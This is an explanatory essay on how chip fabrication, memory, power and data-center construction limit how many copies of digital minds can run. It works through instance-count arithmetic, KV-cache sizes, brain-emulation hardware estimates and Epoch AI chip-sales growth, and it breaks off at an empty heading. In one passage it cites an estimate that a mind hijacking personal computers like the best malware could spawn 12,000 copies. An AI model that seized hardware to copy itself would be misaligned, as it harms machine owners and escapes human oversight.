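# Chip fabrication, power supply and data-center construction as limits on the growth of digital minds

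## How hardware limits the number of running minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes two kinds. An artificial general intelligence comes out of computer science and may have little in common with a human brain. An *emulation*, which Sotala calls an "upload", is made by simulating a particular human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet. Philosophers disagree about whether today's AI models have minds, but a running model uses chips, memory and electricity much as a digital mind would, and almost all measurements of the resources a running copy uses come from such models.

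Digital minds are software, so they are easy to copy. A one-terabyte file takes eighty seconds to cross a network link of 100 gigabits per second. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* treats copying as instantaneous. Sotala compares this with human reproduction. A child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become a productive worker, while a copied mind requires only access to the hardware that runs it.

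A file on a disk does nothing until a computer runs it. An *instance* is one running copy of a digital mind or AI model, with its own ongoing state, so stored files add no instances without machines to run them. *Lead time* is the delay between ordering a machine, plant or connection and having it work, and for chip factories it runs to years. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing because of this delay.

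Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that exact reproduction is easy and fast "provided computer hardware is available". They assume that manufacturers can build hardware rapidly as long as its output pays for its cost. If so, the population of digital minds could grow exponentially, or faster, until something else stops it. In 2026, buyers had the money but could not get all the chips they wanted. This casts some doubt on that assumption, because profitability alone does not determine how fast hardware gets built.

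Fast copying still strongly affects which minds are running. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an operator who deletes one mind can immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition on the same hardware. A population could therefore turn over completely in an afternoon without growing.

### The number of instances

An accounting identity ties the number of instances, N, to hardware:

N = H × a × u / h

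The average number of running instances is H × a × u / h, where H is the stock of working hardware, a is the share of it that operators use to run minds, u is the share of time that this hardware is busy, and h is the hardware that one instance needs. H and h are usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. If a company has a million H100-equivalents, uses half of them to run minds, keeps those busy 80% of the time, and needs a tenth of an H100-equivalent for each instance, it has 4 million instances running on average. Other units work too, as long as H and h use the same one. For example, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, measures how many coding agents a machine can serve per megawatt, which is 1/h when h is measured in megawatts.

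Forecasters already use this arithmetic. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) took projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027, calculated how many top-end Nvidia processors that memory could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents each processor can run. They count each continuously running session of a model as an agent, which is essentially an instance. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents for the most capable models. The figure is about 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less hardware per agent. Most of that gap comes from h. The estimate also effectively sets a and u to 1, since it covers everything the chips could run. Li and Bye warn that slow data-center construction may delay the hardware.

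Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used around 44% of them, or about 480,000, to run models. That was enough for roughly 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Epoch AI divided this by the number of tokens a human worker gets through in a day, using two different conversions, and got a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Each digital worker is a unit of output equal to an eight-hour human day, so the figure is not a count of running copies.

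Epoch AI assumed a "utilization" of 5% to 30%, which is easy to confuse with u. It means the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic that the chip performs while running a model. A chip that spends most of each second waiting on its memory is still occupied, and nobody else can use it, so in the identity that waste belongs in h rather than u.

Shulman and Bostrom, citing the economist Robin Hanson, note that running a mind twice as fast should take close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond human speed. A given stock of hardware can therefore run many slow minds or a few fast ones, so a value of h means little without a stated speed.

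### What can grow, and for how long

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to time gives the growth rates:

g(N) = g(H) + g(a) + g(u) − g(h)

The growth rate of the number of instances equals the growth rate of the hardware, plus the growth rates of the share in use and the busy time, minus the growth rate of the hardware each instance needs. A quantity's *doubling time* is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by its continuous growth rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grow about 2.5-fold a year. The natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.916, so quarterly additions double every 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months.

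Neither a nor u can exceed 1, so raising them can give only a limited, one-time gain. In the example above, raising a from 0.5 to 1 and u from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the population by 2.5. If hardware doubles every nine months, its growth multiplies the population by about the same factor every year.

One-time gains can still be large where a starts low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving users. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing that year. If the even split held for all three, serving their models took 10–15% of the total, and giving them every chip would multiply their instances seven to ten times. That is about three doublings, after which there would be no more chips to reassign. Theft is also a one-time gain,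 since it raises a without changing H. Sotala estimated that a mind able to hijack as many personal computers as the best malware of the day could spawn 12,000 copies of itself.

The hardware needed per mind, h, has no such fixed bound, and it has fallen quickly of late. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which means the hardware needed per agent fell by a factor of about 1.8. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical case in which both h and the total hardware, H, change. Ten million digital workers become 270 million in a year through a fall in h alone, because automated research fits three years of efficiency gains, each a tripling, into one. The next year H doubles as the number of chips doubles, and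 the population reaches 540 million.

Gains in h are less dependable for emulations than for models run only for the work they do. An operator who only wants the work done can replace a large model with a smaller one that does it as well. An emulation must keep reproducing one person's behaviour, so its gains have to come from better simulation methods and better chips.

Even great uncertainty about h has little effect on estimates of how fast N grows. Sotala quotes estimates for an emulation that range from 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second, a factor of ten million. A constant error in h changes N by the same factor at every date, so it leaves the growth rate unchanged but shifts the date when N reaches a given level. A factor of ten million is about 23 doublings, which at nine months each would shift that date by more than seventeen years.

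The identity does not guarantee demand for all these instances. Li and Bye calculate that hardware on the projected scale implies yearly revenues of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion, even if only a fifth of it serves paying customers at current prices. If the leading developers' revenues kept growing fivefold a year, as they have recently, they would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If demand fell short, u would drop first, as chips sat idle, and then H would grow more slowly, as buyers cancelled orders.

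### Stock and flow

H is a *stock*, meaning all the hardware in working order at a given moment. The hardware that manufacturers add to it each quarter or year is a *flow*. The two can grow at quite different rates, and headlines about chip sales are usually about the flow.

Suppose the stock is 30 million H100-equivalents, 10 million are added in the first year, and none wear out yet. In one case additions double every year, and in the other they stay at 10 million.

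| Year | Additions, doubling (millions) | Stock (millions) | Growth of stock | Additions, constant (millions) | Stock (millions) | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 33% | 10 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 50% | 10 | 50 | 25% |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 67% | 10 | 60 | 20% |
| 4 | 80 | 180 | 80% | 10 | 70 | 17% |
| 5 | 160 | 340 | 89% | 10 | 80 | 14% |

If the number of chips added each year keeps doubling, the original stock soon becomes a negligible share of the total, which then doubles at about the same rate. If factories instead add the same number every year, the total still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year.

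If the stock of hardware has doubled every nine months for some time, half of it is less than nine months old. Keeping up that pace requires additions to keep rising. If they held at their latest level, the next doubling would take about thirteen months and the one after that about twenty-six.

Retiring old chips has little effect on the total stock while yearly additions are growing fast, but a large effect once they level off. If additions double every year, scrapping every chip at the age of five removes only about 3% of the stock. If additions stay at 10 million a year, the same rule stops the stock from growing beyond 50 million. How long chips stay in service is less clear. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, though chips stay in wide use after that.

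Published figures for the stock of AI chips are mostly totals of past sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* adds up sales from company accounts and analysts' reports and gets more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI acknowledges that shipped chips are not necessarily in use yet. Some wait for a building or for power, a few may never run, and old ones lose value, so cumulative sales somewhat overstate the working stock.

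### From lithography machine to power connection

The supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chipmakers install these machines in fabs, factories that make chips on silicon discs called wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all AI processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. TSMC joins the processor and memory into one module in a step called advanced packaging, mainly using a process called CoWoS. Manufacturers then mount the modules in servers. The chip can run an instance only once the servers are in a data center with cooling, networking and electricity from the grid or an on-site power plant. According to Epoch AI, output rises only as fast as the slowest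 of these links.

According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90%, by value, of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS advanced chip packaging in 2025. Little of this supply is left to divert from other uses, so further growth in AI chip production has to come from new factories.

New facilities take time to build, so money spent today adds capacity at several different dates. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the big cloud companies' capital spending was on the order of $600 billion. He said part of it pays for computing that comes online the same year, while a good deal goes to set-up.

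How fast can this chain grow with today's companies, machines and building methods? How fast could it grow if digital minds and robots made the fabs, power plants and tools that make more of the same? On the second question, Sotala writes that ever faster minds might design each new computer in less time than the last, until the time needed to physically build the machines became the limit. 80,000 Hours puts the limit at the minimum time for a whole production loop of solar panels, chip fabs and robots, and adds that no one knows how short that is.

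The time it takes to build a plant limits how fast capacity can double. If a plant takes two years to build and capacity is to double every year, capacity must quadruple during construction, so the capacity under construction at any moment must be three times the capacity in operation. This ratio rises to fifteen for a doubling time of six months and to about seventeen million for a doubling time of one month. No industry could sustain that last ratio, so doubling every month would require plants that take far less than two years to build.

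## What one more copy costs in memory and computing

The hardware one instance needs, h in N = H × a × u / h, varies enormously between kinds of digital mind. One more instance of a current language model can take less than a thousandth of a server's memory, while one more emulation of a human brain might take a supercomputer or far more. Much of the gap comes from how much memory copies can share while running.

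### One set of weights, many instances

A language model writes one token at a time. It passes the latest token through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies it by some of the *weights*, the learned numbers that define the model. Layers also contain *attention*, a step that compares the latest token with earlier ones. Attention uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token the instance has read or written. The server stores these lists in the *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token.

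A server runs many instances of one model roughly like this:

1. It loads the weights into its HBM once.
2. When an instance starts, the server processes its whole prompt in a pass called prefill and writes the keys and values into a cache that belongs to that instance alone.
3. The server gathers the latest token of every running instance into a batch. The processors read the weights from memory and apply them to the whole batch, while attention reads each instance's own cache.
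4. Every instance gets one new token, every cache grows by one entry, and the server returns to step 3. Instances join and leave the batch as their tasks begin and end.

Generating text leaves the weights unchanged, so all the instances can use the same copy. Let M be the server's total memory, W the size of the weights and S the *per-instance state*, which here is mostly KV cache. Memory runs out when W + B × S = M, so the largest number of instances is

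B = (M − W) / S

DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, for example, has 671 billion weights and a cache of 70.272 kilobytes per token (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). At one byte per weight, W is 671 GB. An instance with 100,000 tokens of context, about the length of a novel, needs a cache of 7.03 GB. A hypothetical server with 1,000 GB of HBM, roughly what a dozen H100s hold, could therefore run (1,000 − 671) / 7.03, or 46, such instances.

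*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the lab's paper on a newer model, reports a cache of 890 bytes per token. The main network has 552 billion weights, and another 196 billion are in lookup tables that the server can keep in ordinary memory. The cache for 100,000 tokens takes 92 MB, including a fixed part of about 3 MB, so the same server could hold about 4,900 instances.

| Model | Weights at one byte each | Cache per token | Cache at 100,000 tokens | Instances in 1,000 GB |
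|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 72 GB | 327.7 KB | 32.8 GB | 28 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 405 GB | 516.1 KB | 51.6 GB | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 GB | 70.3 KB | 7.0 GB | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 GB | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB | about 4,900 |

Qwen's weights take up about a ninth as much memory as DeepSeek-V3's, but fewer instances of Qwen fit in memory because each one needs a larger cache. These instance counts are upper limits, since real servers also need memory for intermediate results.

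Servers that pool their memory can share one copy of the weights, which leaves more room for instances. If ten of these servers shared one copy of DeepSeek-V3, they could hold 1,327 instances, or about 133 per server instead of 46. In a very large pool, one more instance takes just S of memory.

### What each step costs

Besides space in memory, an instance needs memory traffic and arithmetic for every new token. Zhao and colleagues explain that generating text for a single instance performs few operations on each number fetched from memory, so the processor is idle much of the time. Batching lets one read of the weights serve every instance in the batch, but each instance has its own cache, which must be read separately. In a model whose attention reads the whole cache, one more instance therefore adds S bytes of reading to every step.

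An H100 can read its 80 GB of memory about forty times a second. If the memory is full and each step reads all of it, no instance can generate more than about forty tokens per second. Adding more H100s and filling them with more instances does not raise that limit. Running each instance faster requires leaving more of the memory empty, so each chip holds fewer instances.

Arithmetic sets another ceiling. Each weight that a token passes through costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Both DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network: 37 billion of the weights in DeepSeek-V3, and 16 billion in V4.1-Flash when it generates text. A token from V4.1-Flash thus costs about 32 billion operations, plus a little for attention. The arithmetic ceiling is

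B = e × C / (F × v)

where C is the peak number of operations per second, e the fraction of that peak the chips achieve, F the operations per token and v the tokens per second that each instance generates. A dozen H100s have a peak of about 12 × 10^15 operations per second. If they achieve 30% of it, the top of the range that Epoch AI assumed, they can run 2,250 instances of V4.1-Flash at 50 tokens per second. Memory would hold 4,900 at 100,000 tokens each, so arithmetic binds first. At a million tokens each, memory would hold only about 500. The crossover for this machine and this speed comes at about 220,000 tokens of context.

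The network also limits how fast an instance can run. The experts of a large model are spread over many chips, so each layer has to send tokens to the right chips and collect the results. For DeepSeek-V3 on 400-gigabit network links, Zhao and colleagues calculate that this communication takes 242 microseconds per layer. Over 61 layers, that adds up to 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits speed to 67 tokens per second. For a rack of 72 chips with much faster links, their theoretical limit is about 1,200 tokens per second. NVIDIA reports more than 150 tokens per second per user for the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro on such a rack.

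Prices give a rough idea of what one more instance costs to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists it at $15 per million output tokens and a speed of about 33 tokens per second. At that rate, one instance writing without a break would cost its user about $1.80 an hour, plus a charge for what it reads. The price also has to cover idle machines and any profit, so the hardware cost of one more instance is probably lower.

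### Smaller caches and longer lives

Engineers have shrunk S in several ways. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all its attention heads (the parallel units that do the comparing) into one short list per layer. DeepSeek-V4 also merges neighbouring tokens, storing one entry for every 4 tokens in some layers and one for every 128 in others. The open-source project vLLM, which makes software for serving models, calculates that a million tokens need 9.62 GiB of cache in DeepSeek-V4, against 83.9 GiB in the preceding design at the same precision. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lower precision brings the cache down to about 2% of what a common older kind of attention would need.

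V4.1-Flash goes further by letting layers reuse each other's caches. Only four of its forty layers write their own long-range cache. Three of those store one entry per two tokens and the fourth stores one per token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. With most numbers cut to four bits, each entry takes 356 bytes. That comes to 890 bytes per token, and DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much.

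Sparse attention reduces memory traffic and arithmetic. In each layer, an instance of V4.1-Flash uses at most 512 selected cache entries, plus the last 128 tokens. Generating a token with a million tokens of context therefore takes only a quarter more operations than generating one with 4,000. But all the entries have to stay in storage, because any of them might be needed later.

Linear attention stops the cache from growing by replacing the list of keys and values with a table of fixed size. In the version that *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes, each new token's key retrieves a value from the table, and the layer writes back only the difference between that value and the token's own, while old entries gradually decay. In Kimi K3, the table is a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary attention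 head of the same width would fill that space after 64 tokens. A table this small cannot hold everything, which is presumably why designers keep some ordinary layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 whose cache still grows.

Longer tasks increase the memory each copy needs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes the strain on HBM and disks to agents that run for a long time and read a lot. At 50 tokens per second, an instance fills a million-token context in about five and a half hours. A year at that rate would produce 1.6 billion tokens. Even at 890 bytes per token, the cache would reach 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights stored at one byte each. A mind that runs for years on this design has to discard most of its context, summarise it, or store what it has learned elsewhere.

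A paused agent takes up disk space but almost none of the scarcer hardware that a running one needs, because the server can move its cache out of HBM. DeepSeek keeps the long-range part of the cache on solid-state disks for at least 72 hours.

Copies made partway through a task can also share the cache up to the moment of copying. Suppose a DeepSeek-V3 instance with 100,000 tokens of context splits into many copies, and each then adds 10,000 tokens. The server stores the shared 7 GB once, plus 0.7 GB for each copy, so it can hold 458 copies instead of 42. Serving software already reuses the cache for shared openings; vLLM does so in blocks of 256 tokens. The saving shrinks as the copies' own contexts grow.

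### Instances that learn

Everything so far relies on the weights staying fixed. An instance that learns something permanently usually has to store it in weights of its own.

The way to give each instance its own weights that takes the least memory is a small private *adapter*. A common kind leaves a large matrix of weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. For a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers, two thin matrices of width 16 hold 320,000 numbers, or about 0.3% of the original 100 million. The adapter then counts toward S, along with the cache. If every instance of DeepSeek-V3 had an adapter 0.3% the size of the model's weights, or 2 GB, the example server would hold 36 instances instead of 46. For V4.1-Flash the same percentage comes to 1.7 GB, about eighteen times the size of the cache, and the number of instances would fall from about 4,900 to about 260. Personal weights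 therefore reduce the number of instances by a much larger proportion when caches are compressed.

An instance that keeps adjusting all its weights eventually shares none of them with other instances. The maximum number of instances is then M / (W + S), which is close to M / W. The 1,000 GB server can hold only one such instance of either DeepSeek model.

An instance that keeps learning also needs more memory and computing. The method DeepSeek used to train most of V4.1-Flash keeps a running average of past changes for each weight, and a learning instance has to store those averages too. Zhao and colleagues put training DeepSeek-V3 at about 250 billion operations per token. Generating a token with that model takes about 74 billion, not counting attention, so an instance that learned from everything it read would need roughly three times the arithmetic.

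An instance with its own weights also loses the benefit of batching, because each read of the weights serves only one token. DeepSeek-V3 would have to read about 37 GB per token. Zhao and colleagues note that a server with a consumer graphics chip, costing about $10,000, can run the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second. No consumer chip can hold the model's 671 GB of weights, so most of them have to sit in cheaper, slower memory. A private mind of this size and speed therefore costs about as much as one such server, and most of what it cannot share with other instances is memory.

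After some learning, related copies could still share the parts of their weights that had not changed. Operating systems have long shared memory this way through copy-on-write, in which two programs use the same block until one of them changes it, and only then does the system make a second copy of that block. If learning changed 1% of DeepSeek-V3's weights, each copy would need 6.7 GB of its own, slightly less than its cache at 100,000 tokens. If learning changed every weight slightly, no block would stay identical and exact sharing would save nothing. The server could still store a rough version of each difference, which at one bit per weight would take 84 GB per copy, an eighth of the full set. Only experiments could settle whether a mind rebuilt from such a rough record would behave like the one that did the learning.

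### Estimates for a human-like mind

A mind might do everything a human can without being built like a brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) estimates how much computing that would take, given the right software. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, which is about the peak speed of one H100. Carlsmith considers requirements from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, equivalent to between a hundredth of an H100 and a hundred H100s, and gives a probability under 10% that more than 10^21, or a million H100s, would be needed.

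Carlsmith's figures estimate how much computing would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. An instance of V4.1-Flash running at 50 tokens per second uses about 1.6 × 10^12 operations per second, several times below the bottom of the plausible range, and it already handles everyday coding and office work. The estimates also leave out memory and memory bandwidth, so h cannot be calculated from them alone. If human-level minds shared weights and had small caches, arithmetic might well determine how much hardware one more mind needs.

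Emulation is more demanding because it has to reproduce the workings of a particular brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the requirements in a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their estimates depend on how much biological detail an emulation must include. The last two columns of the table below convert them into H100s, assuming each has 80 GB of memory and performs 10^15 operations per second.

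| Level of detail | Memory (TB) | Operations per second | H100s to hold it | H100s to run it in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 600 | 1 |
| Spiking neurons | 8,000 | 10^18 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10,000 | 10^22 | 125,000 | 10 million |
| Metabolites | 10^6 | 10^25 | 12.5 million | 10 billion |
| Proteins | 10^7 | 10^26 | 125 million | 100 billion |
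| States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 1.25 billion | 1 trillion |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^9 | 10^30 | 12.5 billion | 10^15 |
| Single molecules | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 4 × 10^15 | 10^28 |

At the level of spiking neurons, the 8,000 terabytes come from 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons) at 8 bytes each. The roadmap assumes a thousand time steps per second, so its 10^18 operations per second are about one per synapse per step. Memory then requires a hundred times as many chips as arithmetic. At the next, more detailed level, where the emulation tracks electrical activity in many small compartments of each neuron, arithmetic requires eighty times as many chips as memory. Whether memory or arithmetic determines the number of chips needed therefore depends on the level of detail, and nobody knows which level is sufficient.

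Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation*, still call hardware requirements "radically uncertain". They worked through two simplified cases, one with very simple spiking neurons and one that divides each neuron into five compartments and includes changes in synapses that last up to a few seconds. They conclude that a human brain would need a large cluster, within reach of frontier systems such as xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 H100s. The requirements could be higher, since realistic neurons might need hundreds of compartments and both cases leave out supporting cells and the chemicals that modulate whole brain regions.

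Both cases also leave out lasting changes to synapses, so these emulations could not form new memories. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap compares an emulation without any synaptic change to a severely confused person with amnesia.

Large simulations suggest that memory and communication are the practical obstacles. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, about a twentieth of the roadmap's synapse count. It ran on 14,012 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Each chip's memory largely determined how many neurons it could hold. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) also identifies memory size, memory access and communication as the bottleneck, rather than computation.

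The supercomputer El Capitan has the same imbalance. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, it performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second, enough for the roadmap's spiking level, but its 5.4 petabytes of HBM are only two thirds of what that level needs. They also report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Updating synapses only when a signal arrives can cut the arithmetic roughly a hundredfold, but the synapses' state still has to stay in memory.

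A simulation can avoid storing its wiring if a formula can generate it. The roadmap mentions a 2005 simulation that handled 10^15 synapses on 27 ordinary processors by recomputing the connections whenever it needed them. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days. An emulation of a particular person cannot use this method, because no formula generates that person's synapses.

### What copies of one brain could share

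At the moment of copying, two emulations of the same person are identical and could share everything. Their synapses then change as each has its own experiences. If they could no longer share anything, B would be M / W, and each new copy would need as much memory as the original.

Copies might share part of this record, however. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) estimates about 50 bits per synapse, or six petabytes for a human brain. Twenty of those bits identify the neuron that a signal comes from, and another 10 to 13 give the synapse's position. About 10 bits describe the state that changes as the brain runs, or 1.25 petabytes in total. Half of the roadmap's 8 bytes per synapse describe wiring and half describe state. By these estimates, if copies had identical wiring and shared one record of it, each extra copy would need between a fifth and a half of the original's memory.

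This is probably optimistic. Sandberg and Bostrom note that long-term memory may change the connections themselves as well as their strength. The copies would also have to run side by side, with each chip handling the same patch of brain for all of them. Otherwise, the chips would have to fetch the shared wiring over slow links.

Lower precision could save as much as sharing does. NEST, a widely used brain simulator, uses 64 bits to store the strength of each synapse and 24 to store its delay. *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight* (2021) finds that important features of network activity survive when the strengths are stored in far fewer bits. This doesn't show that a person's memories would also survive.

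Even if copies shared their wiring data, each emulation at the spiking level would need about 16,000 H100s to hold its 1.25 petabytes of private state, but only 1,000 to do the arithmetic. Memory would still determine how many H100s another copy needs, so the supply of HBM would matter more than the supply of processors. If emulations have to track electrical activity within neurons, each copy needs about 10 million H100s for the arithmetic, and sharing memory hardly reduces that number.

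Emulations that did not learn could share far more memory. An operator might start copies from one saved state, let them work for a few hours without lasting changes to their synapses, and then delete them. If their synapses also had no short-term state, the copies could share one set of synaptic strengths, as copies of a language model share weights. At a few bytes for each of 10^11 neurons, the state unique to each copy would take less than a terabyte. The main hardware needed for each copy would then be the 1,000 H100s for arithmetic.

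## How fast the world's AI hardware is growing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as buyers rushed for Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia's accounts up to July 2026 included no sales of its newest chips, Rubin.

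### How Epoch AI counts chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips of each model they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind these growth rates, therefore combines company accounts and disclosures with analysts' estimates and press reports. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from reported revenue and estimates how many chips of each model it represents. It estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025 at around $43,000 each, or $23.3 billion in total. A B300 is rated to perform about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

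Google gets its AI chips, known as TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates their number from Broadcom's accounts. The figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain. Large data centers full of Trainiums set a minimum for the count, but the central estimate relies on indirect evidence. Most of the database's error ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction.

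If Epoch AI overestimated every quarter by the same proportion, the growth rate would still be right. Changes from one quarter to the next are less reliable, because some estimates begin as yearly or half-yearly totals that Epoch AI spreads evenly over the quarters.

### Why an earlier estimate was higher

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), a doubling every seven months. The October estimate differs mainly in the period it covers. It starts in 2024, while the January estimate fits one exponential trend to all quarters since 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023.

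Wider coverage may also have raised the January figure, because Epoch AI's data includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI expects this to have little effect on the growth rate, since it puts the three companies at under 10% of production in early 2024. But its own estimates for that period give them a quarter of the computing power sold. Some of the apparent growth between 2023 and 2024 therefore comes from the wider coverage.

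Epoch AI also presented the January figure as growth in total computing capacity, although it had fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The two growth rates differed slightly in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the world's total capacity tripled that year, while the capacity added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

If the stock was 100 at the end of 2024, additions were 200 in 2025 and 200 / 2.7 = 74 in 2024. The stock was therefore only 26 at the end of 2023 and grew almost fourfold in 2024. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year from here, they will be 500 in 2026 and 1,250 in 2027. The stock will then grow 2.7-fold in 2026, from 300 to 800, and 2.6-fold in 2027, to 2,050. Because the stock was small relative to annual sales, its growth slows toward 2.5-fold a year even if sales growth holds steady.

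### More chips and better chips

Sales of computing power can grow because companies sell more chips or because each chip is more powerful. Adding up Epoch AI's estimates for each chip model separates these two causes. The table covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

| Seller and quarter | Chips sold (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
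| Nvidia, Q3 2023 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Nvidia, Q3 2024 | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Nvidia, Q3 2025 | 1.03 | 2.37 | 2.30 |
| All five, Q3 2024 | 2.25 | 1.36 | 0.60 |
| All five, Q3 2025 | 2.70 | 3.89 | 1.44 |

In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the number of chips the five companies sold rose by only 20%, while the average chip became 2.4 times as powerful. Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips than a year before but almost three times as much computing power, because it had switched from the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) to Blackwell (the B200 and B300).

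The year before, by contrast, Nvidia's chip sales grew 2.7-fold while the average chip got slightly weaker, partly because many of those sold were H20s, a slower model for the Chinese market. Performance jumps when a new generation arrives, so one year's split between sales growth and performance growth is a poor guide to the next year's.

More recently, growth has come more from the number of chips than from improvements to each chip, at least for Google. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. The combined computing power of each quarter's shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip became about a fifth more powerful.

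The number of chips understates how much industry's output has to grow, because newer chips are bigger. A B200 has two large pieces of silicon and draws up to 1,200 watts, while an H100 has one and draws up to 700. Chip sales rose by 20%, but the combined maximum power draw of the chips sold roughly doubled, from 1.1 to 2.1 gigawatts. The power figures leave out Amazon's oldest chips, for which Epoch AI gives no power draw. Computing power per watt rose only about 1.5-fold.

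### Computing power per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculated performance per dollar by dividing the combined peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation.

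This measure also grows unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The performance of new chips has risen much faster than their price. Nvidia's GB300, the rack version of the B300, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance.

If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49% more of it each year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 / 1.49). Epoch AI's figures for 2025 are close to that, with spending on the chips it tracks rising 1.6-fold, from about $120 billion to $196 billion. If spending stopped growing and computing power per dollar kept rising 49% a year, the computing power sold would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months.

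Prices reflect profit margins as well as technology. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers, while Nvidia's price includes its profit margin. If Nvidia cut that margin, computing would become cheaper even if fabs produced no additional chips.

### Capacity to run agents

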